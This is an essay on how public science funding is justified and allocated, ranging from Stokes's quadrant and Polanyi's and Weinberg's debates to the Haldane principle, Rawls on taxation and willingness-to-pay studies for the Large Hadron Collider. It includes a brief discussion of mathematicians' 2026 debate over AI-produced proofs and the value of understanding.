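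In one of these experiments, Bardeen and Walter Brattain placed two contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that connecting a battery to one increased the current through the other. They had an amplifier, but it worked on a principle nobody had anticipated. A semiconductor has two kinds of charge carrier, and physicists had been neglecting whichever kind was rarer in a given crystal. The new device drew attention to the rarer kind, and Shockley then worked out the theory of a better transistor before anyone built one.

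Bell belongs in Pasteur's cell, because it paid for fundamental research in the hope of better telephone equipment. So does Shockley, who wanted both a theory and an amplifier. But Nelson found that several of the scientists cared little about applications, which would put them in Bohr's cell despite working on the same project. The crucial experiment is also hard to place, because it was a study of surfaces that the group undertook after an amplifier failed, and it unexpectedly produced an amplifier.

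The mathematician Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, was at Bell Labs in the same years. Shannon (1948) begins *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* by noting that new ways of sending signals, which traded bandwidth against noise, had increased interest in a general theory. He proved that every noisy channel has a maximum rate at which a good enough code can carry messages almost without error. If a line flips one binary digit in ten at random, the limit is about 0.53 digits of message for each digit sent. The theorem applies to telegraphs, telephones and compact discs. Shannon proved that good codes exist without showing how to construct them, and engineers spent decades working them out.

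In a 1989 interview in Horgan's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, Shannon said he had started from a specific problem, how best to send signals over a noisy telegraph or telephone line. He also said he had always followed his interests "without much regard for financial value or value to the world". He had told Liversidge (1987), in *Profile of Claude Shannon*, that curiosity drove him and that Bell let him work on what he liked.

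These memories date from some forty years later, but they are consistent. A researcher can take a question from a practical problem and pursue it out of curiosity. Stokes's phrase "considerations of use" could refer to where the question came from, which would place Shannon with Pasteur, or to what he hoped to achieve, which would place him much closer to Bohr.

### Whose motive counts, and when?

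Funders and researchers often want different things from the same project. Stokes recounts that a *Fortune* reporter at a 1948 meeting of the American Physical Society found that the Office of Naval Research had supported 80 percent of the papers. If one of these physicists studied how atoms absorb microwaves simply out of interest, while the Navy paid because it hoped for better radar, the Navy would put the project in Pasteur's cell and the physicist would put it in Bohr's. Project Hindsight and TRACES ran into the same difficulty when they sorted research by purpose.

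The Navy's reasons matter for judging whether it spent its money sensibly, and the physicist's matter for predicting the next experiment. Stokes also gives a stricter test when he describes Pasteur's cell as work that both aims influence "in its course". One can ask whether the scientist would do anything differently if the hope of a use disappeared. The imaginary physicist would not, so the Navy is buying pure basic research for a practical reason. Bardeen and Brattain might well have done something else, because the failed amplifier had led the group to study surfaces.

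A funder can also choose a field for its usefulness and let researchers choose the problems. Nelson describes Bell doing this through hiring. Bell employed no geneticists and few organic chemists, because advances in those subjects were unlikely to improve telephones, but it seldom told the scientists it hired what to study.

Motives also change over time. Stokes applies his label only to the mature Pasteur, because the young Pasteur had studied crystals with no use in mind. Bohr's ideas later had enormous practical consequences, but his work remains pure basic research because he was not aiming at them. Because the grid sorts research by its aims, it suits describing a decision to fund research, when aims are all a funder can know. It is much less useful for judging afterwards whether the decision was good.

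### Are the labels themselves harmful?

Venkatesh Narayanamurti, Tolu Odumosu and Lee Vinsel object to this reliance on initial motives. In *RIP*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2013, they credit Stokes with useful preliminary work but complain that he kept the words "basic" and "applied". They think the words do harm because policymakers use them to decide that government should fund basic research and leave applied research to the market. They prefer to speak of discovery, which creates new knowledge about the world, and invention, which creates a tool, device or process for a specific purpose. Each leads to more of the other, in what they call the discovery-invention cycle.

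Their evidence is a chain of six Nobel Prizes in physics between 1956 and 2009. The transistor was both a discovery and an invention, since the Bell team had to build the device to demonstrate the effect. Later inventors made semiconductors in thin layers, which allowed lasers to work at practical temperatures. Other physicists used this work to confine electrons to a flat sheet, where they unexpectedly found something that behaved like a particle with a third of an electron's charge. That discovery led to applications, including high-frequency transistors for mobile phones.

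This history is a good argument against a rule that government should pay for discovery and leave invention to firms. The market-failure argument does not support that rule either, because it can apply to inventions as well as discoveries.

The history counts less against Stokes, because he also thought that science and technology develop along separate paths that sometimes change each other's direction. Klahr points out that readers usually ignore the diagram in which Stokes drew this. The new terms also work much like the old ones. Narayanamurti and his co-authors place the transistor where discovery and invention overlap, as Stokes placed Pasteur where understanding and use overlap.

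The two schemes do classify different things. Discovery and invention are results, whereas Stokes classified research by its aims. People can agree more easily about results, but funders have to decide before there are any. Narayanamurti and colleagues want government to support long-term projects with "clear public utility", whether they seek knowledge or technology. It is hard to see how the fractional charge could have passed that test in advance, since even its discoverers did not expect it.

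When people asked Shockley whether an experiment he was planning was pure or applied, he thought it more important to know whether it would produce new and lasting knowledge about nature. That is a sensible way to choose between two experiments on semiconductors, but it doesn't help a funder choose between semiconductor research and botany.

### When everyone claims both aims

If a funder favours Pasteur's quadrant, applicants have a reason to say their work belongs there. A physicist can add a paragraph about energy or health to an old proposal without changing the research. Klahr found signs of this pressure in research on learning and neighbouring fields. One scholar placed all of the learning sciences in Pasteur's quadrant. Two others complained that researchers were under pressure to contribute both to theory and to improving society. Two management scholars wrote that academics without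 both interests probably should not work in professional schools. These examples don't prove that applicants misdescribe their research, but they do show that applicants could gain by doing so.

Klahr blames the preference for Pasteur's corner of the grid on a misreading, since Stokes did not rank any cell above the others. Some authors add arrows to the grid so that all research seems to be moving toward that corner. But the preference has some basis in Stokes's own lecture, where he calls for more emphasis on Pasteur's kind of work.

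A funder can avoid much of the problem by not asking scientists about their motives. Stokes wanted elected government to judge what society needs and scientists to judge which research is promising. An agency might, for example, choose to support research on batteries and then pick the best proposals on scientific grounds. It would not matter if the winners were motivated only by curiosity, just as Shannon's curiosity was not a problem for Bell. Whole disciplines could still exaggerate their relevance to batteries, but an agency can check a few of these claims more easily than the private motives of thousands of applicants.

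### What a funder can justify

Stokes's scheme is best used to defend fundamental research in fields that matter to the funder, without promising any particular product. Nelson supplied the reasoning in his study of the transistor. If a project could pay off in many ways, it makes little sense to justify it by one of them, especially one that may fail. For a company with a wide range of technologies, he thought, scientific promise was probably a better guide than predicted inventions, provided the field was close enough to the company's business. A firm with few products would usually do better not to do basic research. A government has wider interests than any company, so the argument should apply to it more strongly.

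Two articles in Issues in Science and Technology make similar proposals. *A Vision of Jeffersonian Science* ties basic research closely to the national interest, and *The False Dichotomy* calls for a "third way" between science that the public finds irrelevant and applied research that agencies manage too narrowly. All of these proposals let officials explain to taxpayers why a field is being funded, while leaving scientists free to choose their experiments.

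None of this gives a reason to fund research in Bohr's cell. Stokes respected such work and thought it sometimes led to technology, but his grid only sorts research by its aims. It doesn't show how much each kind returns or how to divide a budget. It may make pure research harder to defend, since a legislator who learns that scientists can pursue understanding and use together may ask why the public should fund those who pursue only understanding.

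In the early 1930s, Karl Jansky of Bell Labs traced static that interfered with radio-telephone calls and found that some of it came from the Milky Way. This discovery began radio astronomy. Nelson names Jansky as one of the first-rate scientists whom Bell asked to change their line of research. That was a reasonable request for a telephone company, and a government that funded science only where it could see a use would have had the same reason to make it.

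## Who should decide which science gets paid for?

Stokes wanted elected governments to judge what society needs and scientists to judge which research is promising. British scientists had been arguing since the 1930s over whether a government could judge society's needs without damaging the science.

### Bernal's case for planning

J. D. Bernal, a leading crystallographer and a communist, argued in *The Social Function of Science* (1938) that there was no longer any technical reason for hunger, war and most disease. He blamed outdated political and economic systems, which kept people from using what science offered and left useful research badly short of money.

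He set out the case at length in a 1939 book with the same title. According to a passage from the book that the physicist Athene Donald quotes in *How Much Does the Scientific Ecosystem Change over Time?* (Occam's Typewriter, 2025), Britain chose its research when "somebody who knows the Prime Minister" suggested doing something for a particular branch. Anyone who rejects planning has to compare it with arrangements like this one, in which influential people already choose.

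According to an article in Times Higher Education, Bernal and his allies instead wanted planners who knew both science and society's needs to pick priority areas and balance basic and applied research, but not to run science as part of the civil service. The group also thought parts of physics had become too expensive to advance without large-scale state support. Bernal saw no conflict between planning and freedom, because he believed scientists already worked willingly for a common purpose, guided by advice rather than orders.

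Bernal's main evidence was the contrast between British and Soviet science. In the admiring essay *JD Bernal*, Sheehan (2021) concedes that Soviet science sometimes impressed him more than it deserved. Bernal also equivocated over Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose campaign against genetics had Stalin's support. Lysenko's rise is better evidence against letting a state decide what is true than against letting it decide what to study, since a government can spend less on genetics without denying that genes exist. But the two powers are hard to separate when one authority controls every job and grant, and Bernal's own essay contains no safeguard against that.

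Bernal also thought the Second World War had taught scientists how to work quickly and effectively. But Henry Tizard, who chaired key committees on radar and the atomic bomb, thought war stimulates some branches of science while slowing the advance of knowledge as a whole (quoted in Edgerton, *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*). Bush had said much the same.

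### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at the University of Manchester, became Bernal's main opponent. Fehér, in *Science and Liberalism*, traces Polanyi's hostility to planning partly to a 1935 visit to the Soviet Union. On that visit, the Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin told Polanyi that people distinguished pure from applied science only because of conflicts within capitalism.

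Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, begins by asking what would happen if scientists could not learn of one another's results. People shelling peas would shell as many in separate rooms as they would together, but isolated scientists would use up the problems they already had and then stop making progress. So scientists must be coordinating their work, although nobody directs them.

He compares scientists to people solving a huge jigsaw puzzle against the clock. Dividing the pieces among the helpers would fail, because few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together. The best method is to let everyone work on the same puzzle in full view, so that each person can see what the others have placed and decide what to try next, without needing to know the final picture. If one person directed everyone, the group could make only the moves that person saw.

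Somebody still has to turn away cranks and decide who gets grants, yet no scientist understands more than a small part of science. Polanyi answered that scientists can judge work close to their own. Astronomers can assess some physics, physicists some chemistry, and so on as far as medicine. They look for plausibility, originality and scientific value. Scientific value combines accuracy, importance to theory and the interest of the subject. Physics is more accurate than biology, but living things are more interesting, so papers in the two fields can have equal merit. He argued that the same standards spread across all of science because neighbouring fields overlap.

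Standards may not spread as reliably as he thought. Suppose the judges in each field set a standard 5 percent lower than the judges in the field before. Neighbours would barely notice the difference, but after 20 such steps the standard would be about 36 percent of the original.

Polanyi concluded from this system that funders should move money away from fields where it produces little of scientific merit and towards fields where more money would produce better work. In practice this means funding the best people, whatever their field. Manchester's physics professors had successively specialised in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays, because each time the university appointed the most eminent person it could get.

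Polanyi left usefulness out of the rule because he thought nobody could predict it. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on BBC radio what technical uses relativity might have, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Secrecy partly explains their failure, since the scientists building the bomb could have answered. But Einstein could not have planned for the bomb when he began working on relativity, and Polanyi notes that the bomb also needed a dozen or more later discoveries.

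Fehér objects that the jigsaw shows only that outside direction is unnecessary, not that it does harm. This is a little unfair, since a supervisor who dictated every move would slow everyone down, but the planners had not asked for such a supervisor. Choosing priority areas is more like choosing which puzzles to buy, and people who coordinate well on one puzzle may still need someone to make that choice.

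Polanyi also cited an episode from 1945, when the committee that distributed government money to British universities asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to identify neglected subjects. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, and the universities took almost no notice. Nobody at Manchester even told Polanyi, its professor of physical chemistry, about a proposed school of analytical chemistry. He took the episode as proof that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do spontaneously. It is a poor test of that claim, because the Society had no money to offer and no power over the universities.

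### Weinberg's criteria

Alvin Weinberg, director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre for nuclear research, thought somebody had to choose between fields. His "Criteria for Scientific Choice" came out in 1963 in *Minerva*, which had just published Polanyi's essay, and the National Institutes of Health's *Science, Public Policy and the Scientist Administrator* reprints a version of it. American government spending on research and development had grown from $1.6 billion in 1950 to $14 billion in 1962, so officials had rarely needed to refuse one field to pay for another. Weinberg expected this to end. He warned that if scientists would not choose, congressional committees and budget officials would choose for them.

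The usual way to get advice was to convene a panel of specialists. Weinberg complained that on such panels the "judge, jury, plaintiff, and defendant are usually one and the same". Oceanographers think oceanography is very important, so they recommend more of it. Even honest specialists have this problem. They know better than anyone whether a colleague does good work, but they all assume the work is worth doing, so they are badly placed to question that assumption. Scientific journals don't solve the problem, because authors and referees in a narrow field take the same things for granted.

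Weinberg therefore separated two kinds of criteria. Internal criteria concern how well scientists can do the work: whether the field is ready for rapid progress, and whether its people are able. Specialists can judge both. External criteria are reasons from outside the field for doing the work at all, and he named three:

- **Technological merit:** the research serves a technical goal that is itself worth reaching.
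- **Scientific merit:** the research helps to explain things in neighbouring sciences.
- **Social merit:** the research serves human welfare and values, including less obvious ones such as international cooperation.

Weinberg's definition of scientific merit borrows from the mathematician John von Neumann, who warned that mathematics risks becoming a mass of unimportant details when it moves too far from its sources in the real world. Weinberg thought other sciences ran the same risk, so he proposed putting people from neighbouring fields on every panel. Polanyi could have accepted this proposal, since he also relied on scientists in neighbouring fields to maintain standards, but not the use of technological or social merit to guide pure science.

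### A particle accelerator or molecular biology?

Weinberg applied his criteria to five fields. Two were basic sciences: molecular biology, which studies the molecules that carry and use genetic information, and high-energy physics, which uses large accelerators to study particles smaller than the atomic nucleus. He gave only one letter grade, but he described the rest clearly enough to compare.

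| Criterion | Molecular biology | High-energy physics |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness and people | Highest grades | Plenty to do, and the best people |
| Scientific merit | A+ | Poor; few findings bear on other sciences |
| Technological merit | Probably very high, through medicine | Essentially nil, apart from by-products |
| Social merit | Very high | Essentially nil, but higher if East and West built an accelerator together |

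He concluded that molecular biology should have as much public support as it could absorb. The low grades for high-energy physics would not have troubled him if the field had used few resources. But it used a great deal of money and, above all, brilliant people who could have done more for other sciences.

Polanyi did not discuss this choice, but a funder who followed his rule would make it differently, by disregarding medical benefits and asking where extra money would buy better science. High-energy physics would do much better on that test, since even Weinberg admired its people and its problems.

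Accelerators are still hard to fit into Polanyi's account. Weinberg mentions a proposed international machine costing $500 million and a smaller kind costing $500,000. A thousand laboratories could decide separately whether to buy the small one and learn from each other's results, but the large one needs a single decision before there are any results to learn from. Science this expensive requires a central choice, and Polanyi's jigsaw analogy is little help in making it.

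Weinberg's criteria didn't produce agreement either. In *Two open letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg, 1964), the physicist Victor Weisskopf accepted all three external criteria, and even the sharper definition of scientific merit, but rejected Weinberg's conclusion about high-energy physics. Weisskopf had an obvious interest in the answer because he worked at CERN, the European accelerator laboratory, but Weinberg had one too. He admitted to a "passion" for nuclear energy, the business of his own laboratory, and argued that it deserved strong support even if it scored very low on its people and its relation to other sciences. He thought that within 10 to 15 years engineers could develop reactors to tap an almost unlimited supply of energy. Sixty years later, reactors of that type produce very little of the world's electricity.

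So people can share a list of criteria and still grade their own fields generously. Weinberg also gave no rule for combining the grades, so a funder can emphasise whichever grades favour the field it prefers. The list is still useful because advocates have to explain why outsiders should pay for their work, and outsiders can check part of that explanation. Chemists, for instance, can say whether particle physics has helped them.

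### Kitcher's informed citizens

Weinberg admitted that he did not know who should define a society's values. The philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed an answer in his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*. He called science "well-ordered" if its agenda matched what a representative group of citizens would choose after careful, well-informed discussion.

Kitcher imagined the discussion in stages. Citizens begin with their own preferences. They learn from scientists what different lines of research might reveal and why it would matter, and from one another what others need. They then list the outcomes they want. Experts estimate how likely various projects are to produce those outcomes, and a neutral arbitrator works out which mix of projects would best advance them at each level of spending. Finally, the citizens choose a budget and a mix, voting if they cannot agree.

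Polanyi had said that the popular will should have no part in the pursuit of excellence. Kitcher agreed that simply polling the public would be a mistake, because people who know little about a field may undervalue it. In his proposal, citizens learn about the science before they decide, and they may well conclude that some knowledge is worth having for its own sake. They could choose to pay for the accelerator out of curiosity about the universe, a reason that Weinberg's grades hardly allow for.

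Kitcher's proposal is hard to apply because the discussion is imaginary. He asked governments to arrive at the agenda it would have produced, not to hold it. A minister and a physicist can therefore each claim that informed citizens would take their side, and nobody can prove either wrong. A government could approximate the discussion with a real panel of citizens, but the panel would have to learn about high-energy physics largely from high-energy physicists, which brings back Weinberg's problem with specialists.

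The estimates of likelihood cause more trouble for basic research. When successes are rare, a funder can see 100 projects fail and still not know whether the programme was worth the money. Experts judging a new idea in pure physics have even less evidence, so the citizens' decision would depend on a guess. Citizens could set aside part of the budget for scientists to spend as they see fit, which Kitcher's scheme allows. But then the public would be choosing how much freedom to give scientists without choosing what they study.

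### The Haldane principle

British governments say they use the Haldane principle to decide which science to fund. Under its popular version, ministers may set the research budget, but researchers decide how to spend it. Experts usually date the principle to a 1918 report by a committee led by Richard Haldane, a former lord chancellor.

Edgerton (2018), in *Haldane principle's centenary is a good time to bury its myth*, disputes this origin. The head of Britain's main research council published a history of the council in 1962 that never mentioned the principle. Edgerton traces the idea to 1963 and 1964, when the Conservative politician Lord Hailsham used it to attack Labour's plans for science. Hailsham meant that independent councils of "industrialists, scientists and other eminent persons" should control research in areas such as industry and medicine, which is not the same as letting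 researchers decide. LSE's *Lessons from the past* (2019) says Haldane recommended that research councils work alongside government departments that ran their own research, each for different purposes and under different kinds of control.

The principle can be sound even if its history is invented, but its meaning keeps changing, which is a bigger problem. In 2009 John Denham, the minister responsible for science, said that it let researchers settle detailed priorities while the government set the overall strategy. Edgerton joked that even the wife of Romania's communist dictator could have accepted the part about researchers. The physicist Richard Jones noted on his blog Soft Machines that, before the 2015 election, the government read the principle as recognising ministers' role in "long-term and large-scale strategic investment decisions". He pointed out that new institutes also have running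 costs, which must be funded. A minister who chooses a building can therefore limit what researchers can choose later.

Parliament put the Haldane principle into law in 2017, when it created UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) to oversee the research councils. The original bill did not mention the principle. Jones observed in Soft Machines' *The Higher Education and Research Bill, the Haldane principle* that the draft let ministers direct how UKRI allocated its grants and obliged UKRI to comply. Weir, writing for the Campaign for Science and Engineering, listed the definition of the principle among the changes in the final version.

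Section 103 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* defines the Haldane principle as the view that decisions on individual research proposals are best made after evaluating their "quality and likely impact", for example by peer review. Ministers must "have regard to" this principle when they fund or direct the research councils' work. This means they have to consider it, but researchers have no veto, and UKRI must still obey ministers' directions. Ministers also request and approve UKRI's overall strategy, as Wonkhe's *Can the Secretary of State tell UKRI what to do* explains.

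This definition protects much less than the popular version does. It covers individual proposals, not fields, so it gives no guidance on whether to build an accelerator or expand molecular biology. It describes how to evaluate a proposal without stating who should make the final decision. Parliament also included likely impact, which is one of Weinberg's external considerations, although many researchers regard the rule as a defence against such considerations.

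### Can anyone foresee what a field will be good for?

Bernal, Polanyi, Weinberg and Kitcher all wanted scientists to have a large say in how research is done. They disagreed about whether anyone can predict a field's benefits to society well enough to compare it with other fields. Polanyi thought this impossible, and if he was right, scientific merit is the only sensible guide for funding pure science. The others' approaches to funding relied on at least rough predictions. Weinberg thought such predictions reasonable because he believed useful surprises from unrelated research were the exception.

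A whole field can be easier to predict than any project within it, so Polanyi's example of relativity, a single theory, does not settle the question. Weinberg could not have known which experiments in molecular biology would matter, but he was right that the field would help doctors understand cancer and viral disease. His failure with reactors shows that such forecasts can be wrong even when a technology is close to use. For number theory or the study of distant galaxies, a grade for technological merit would be little more than a guess.

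Weinberg still strongly favoured public money for science that scored zero on every external criterion, provided that good people did it, the field was ready and the cost was small. He argued that society already supported artists and musicians on those terms and could do the same for scientists.

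## Is knowledge worth public money if nobody ever uses it?

Robert Wilson, the physicist who built Fermilab, also compared science with the arts when he asked Congress to pay for a particle accelerator in Illinois. Perricone's *Some Words of Wilson* reproduces the April 1969 hearing at which Senator John Pastore asked Wilson whether the machine had anything to do with national security. Wilson answered that it had no military value and concerned only such things as "the dignity of men, our love of culture". Pastore then asked whether it would help the country compete with the Russians. Wilson replied that it had to do with whether Americans were good painters, sculptors and poets. He said the new knowledge would do nothing directly to defend the country "except to make it worth defending".

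Wilson is often quoted by people who think knowledge is worth buying even if nobody ever uses it. But he also conceded in his testimony that the accelerator might matter against the Russians in the long run, as "a developing technology". The American Physical Society's account of the hearing leaves out those words. The episode is also weak evidence that such arguments persuade sceptics. Congress approved the money even though some members had doubts about the price, but the quotations site WIST notes that Pastore already supported the laboratory. He may have been giving Wilson an opening.

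### How useless was Flexner's useless knowledge?

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had made a longer case thirty years earlier in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939). He recalls a conversation with George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, who planned to spend his fortune on education in useful subjects. Flexner asked him to name the most useful scientist in the world, and Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi's contribution to radio was negligible, because James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz had done the essential work with no thought of using it.

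This argument is about use, since Flexner was telling Eastman that someone else had been more useful than the man he picked. Much of the essay continues this way, describing discoveries that became valuable although the discoverers had no application in mind. The publisher's summary of a later edition, by Flexner and Dijkgraaf, makes the same appeal, arguing that there would be no computer chips without quantum mechanics.

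Flexner also made a bolder argument, that a poem, a symphony or a mathematical truth needs no further justification. Backreaction's *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (2012) quotes his plea for abolishing the word "use", even though this would free "some harmless cranks" and waste some money. His argument would be just as strong if Maxwell's equations had never led to radio, whereas the story about Marconi would be worthless as a defence of science.

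To justify public spending, it needs three premises:

1. Some knowledge is good in itself, whether or not anyone uses it.
2. The state may tax people to buy goods of this kind.
3. The amount it spends on this particular knowledge is right.

Wilson and Flexner argued mainly for the first. A taxpayer could agree with every word and still object to the bill.

### Answers or understanding?

Nobody would pay a scientist to count the blades of grass in a park, although the total would be a new fact. So if some knowledge is good in itself, it must be for a reason other than novelty. The obvious candidate is that it gives us understanding. AI now offers a way to test this idea, because it can produce mathematical results that no person yet understands.

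In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reported that AI had just solved one of the most famous open problems in the field. The medallists accepted that AI could solve such problems, but wrote that solving them was "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. When AI supplies the solution, people may get the answer without the new ideas or the discussion that makes them easier to learn.

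Working on a problem can bring other benefits even if one never finds the answer. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began with the cubes, 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125. The differences between them are 7, 19, 37 and 61, the differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are all 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of nth powers always leads to a constant, n!, which is 24 for fourth powers. This got him no closer to proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them again in his lessons.

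Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, nevertheless refused to sign. He argues that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, that others solve problems mainly in order to understand, and that neither temperament is wrong. But he is describing what motivates mathematicians, and the public could sensibly pay for understanding even if the mathematicians it funds mainly want to solve problems.

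Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind defends answers more directly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He calls understanding a luxury, in some sense, and points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully understood. He argues that if truths have value whether or not we understand them, we should welcome machines that find more. But he specifies truths "that we find useful", so he too appeals to use.

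If a computer proved a million theorems and stored them on a disk that nobody ever opened, it is hard to see what anyone would gain. An engineer can benefit from a formula without understanding it, but people can gain little from a theorem with no application except by understanding it. So the medallists seem to be right about useless mathematics. In other fields, a bare answer can be worth having. Most people would like to know whether there is life on other planets, even if they only ever learned yes or no.

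The medallists have an interest in this conclusion, since it means the world still needs mathematicians. But the view predates the threat to their profession. Collas (2026) quotes William Thurston, another Fields medallist, who wrote in 1994 that what mathematicians produce is "human understanding". If so, universities have often rewarded the wrong thing. Levent Doğan, whose response appears beside Nguyen's, complains that they have long judged mathematicians by counting papers.

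The emphasis on understanding also makes public funding harder to defend. If the benefit of a theorem lies in understanding it, only those who understand it benefit, and for much of modern mathematics that may be a few dozen specialists. The medallists reply, correctly, that some ideas become tools for the whole population after decades or centuries, but this defends the research by its later use.

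### May the state tax people for it?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls argued that a state may not tax people to support excellence they do not value. He asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it, their talents or what they cared about. Someone who might turn out to have no interest in science would not agree to let enthusiasts spend their taxes on it. Rawls accepted that some achievements are finer than others, but denied that this entitles anyone to a subsidy at other people's expense. He applied this to universities and research institutes as well as to opera and theatre. The state could support them if doing so helped secure equal liberties and served the long-term interests of the worst off, but those are benefits beyond the knowledge itself.

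Wilson liked to compare accelerator builders with the people who built medieval cathedrals, but the comparison supports Rawls's argument more than his own. Many people think a cathedral serves the highest purpose, yet the US Constitution does not let Congress tax everyone to build one. Physics is not a religion, but a citizen who cares nothing for quarks may still ask why public money should support a physicist's idea of a worthwhile life and not a religious believer's.

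Rawls did propose a way to pay for such things through an "exchange branch" of government. This representative body could approve projects that justice does not require, but only if it agreed at the same time on how to share the cost and almost everyone consented. He took this rule from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell.

Suppose a telescope costs 90 in a town of 100 people. Thirty of them would each pay up to 5 for it, and the other 70 would pay nothing. A flat tax of 0.90 per person forces those 70 to buy something they don't want. The exchange branch could instead charge the 30 enthusiasts 3 each, which would still leave them better off and give nobody else a reason to object. If no division of the cost could win consent, the telescope would not be worth building.

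Everyone can enjoy a discovery, whether or not they paid for it, so enthusiasts have a reason to pretend they are indifferent. Rawls admitted that people might conceal their preferences in this way. A real government has no reliable way to charge only the people who want the telescope. Opinions differ enough for this to matter. Smith's *Challenges in Affecting US Attitudes Towards Space Science* reports that in 1997, 48 percent of American adults thought the benefits of space exploration outweighed its costs.

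Private donors avoid this problem because they spend their own money on what they value. Private money financed Flexner's own institute, as Der Standard (2017) notes. He could afford to waste some of it because it did not come from taxpayers.

In 1985 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin suggested a reply to Rawls in his defence of public support for the arts. He argued that a rich culture gives everyone, including people not yet born, more to choose from while leaving the choice to them. Science can do this too, since a child cannot become fascinated by black holes in a society that has never heard of them. This is probably the best defence of taxing people for useless knowledge, but it supports funding astronomy more strongly than funding work on a theorem that only thirty specialists can follow.

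### What would people pay for a discovery?

Even if the state may buy knowledge for its own sake, it has to decide how much. Flexner's argument applies equally to particle physics, Babylonian grammar and the classification of beetles. Money spent on one of these cannot go to the others, or to hospitals. Wilson's painters and poets cost far less than an accelerator. An official choosing between such projects needs some way to compare them.

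One attempt to justify public spending on unused knowledge relies on existence value. Since the 1960s, environmental economists have argued that people value forests and animals they never expect to see. This differs from option value, which is what people would pay to keep a possible future use open, and from bequest value, which is what they would pay to leave something to others. Catalano, Florio and Giffoni applied existence value to discoveries in *Willingness to Pay for Basic Research* (2016). Because a discovery reveals something that already existed, people would be paying for the pleasure of knowing about it rather than to keep it from disappearing, as they might with a forest.

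Existence value differs slightly from what Flexner meant, because he could call a discovery good even if nobody cared about it and its existence value were zero. But existence value has advantages as a reason for public spending. It depends on what citizens want, which partly meets Rawls's objection, and it can be compared with a cost.

Catalano and colleagues measured how much students would pay for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012. Between June 2014 and March 2015, interviewers questioned 1,022 students at five universities in Italy, France, Spain and the UK. After describing the machine, they asked whether the students would make a single payment of €30 towards it and give up other personal spending. Fourteen percent said yes, 49 percent said no and 37 percent did not know. The interviewers also asked how much the students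 would pay as an annual tax for 30 years. Forty-three percent chose €2, the highest amount on offer, 22 percent chose €1, 8 percent chose €0.50 and 27 percent chose nothing. From the answers about the single payment, Catalano and colleagues estimated that the students would make a one-off payment of €7.70 each on average.

The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. A tax of €2 a year for 30 years comes to €60, twice the single payment that only 14 percent accepted. Even with future payments discounted at 5 percent a year, the tax is worth about €31 today. Students have little cash and can expect to earn more later, which may explain part of the difference. They may also have seen the single payment as charity and the tax as something everyone would pay. But the result clearly depends on how the interviewer asks the question, and none of the students had to pay anything.

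The average also leaves out 282 students who were unsure both about contributing at all and about paying €30. If all of them would have paid nothing, the average for the whole sample would fall to about €5.60. The interviewers also asked about only one project. A student willing to give €7.70 for a collider might have offered the same amount for a telescope, or for the two together.

Catalano and colleagues believe their figure is too low, and they recommend larger surveys of the general population. But the figure could equally be too high for the general public, because everyone in the sample was at university and 83 percent said they were interested in science.

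They nevertheless multiplied €7.70 by the 481 million adults in CERN's member states, which gives €3.7 billion, a large sum for knowledge with no known use. But the collider cost about €13.5 billion, so this existence value would cover little more than a quarter of it. The other benefits in a full cost-benefit analysis would have to cover the rest. The collider's cost is about €28 per adult, close to the €30 that most of the students would not agree to pay.

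### Is it a merit to be priceless?

Some defenders of science would say that it is a mistake to put a price on knowledge. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, quotes the American judge Richard Posner on how this position helps physicists answer fears that an accelerator might cause a catastrophe. Posner observed that when physicists admit their work brings no financial return, the admission "stumps" anyone who wants to argue that the costs exceed the benefits, even though it seems to concede a weakness. Johnson, a legal scholar, adds that physicists can use the admission to keep cost-benefit analysis out of the discussion, even when the possible costs include a danger to the public.

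Pointing out that nobody can show the costs exceed the benefits may help win a debate, but it doesn't justify spending money, because nobody can show that the benefits exceed the costs either. The same argument would defend a machine that cost ten times as much, or a rival project competing for the same funds.

Knowledge can be valuable in ways that no survey captures, but a government that pays for it has to choose a sum, and at some price it will refuse. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, an American accelerator, because its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to $12 billion, although the physics was as interesting as before.

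## What do scientists owe the public in return for its money?

Since about 1980, writers on science policy have often described public funding as half of a bargain. Under this supposed "social contract for science", the public gives scientists money and lets them run their own affairs, and in return it receives useful results and honest conduct. Nobody wrote the contract down, and Bush's 1945 report does not mention one.

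In *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000), the political scientist David Guston tried to work out the terms of that contract. He found four assumptions behind both Vannevar Bush's report and a later one by John Steelman, an aide to President Truman: that government and universities would be partners in basic research, that scientists would act with integrity, that their results would turn easily into economic and other benefits, and that politics and science would stay separate.

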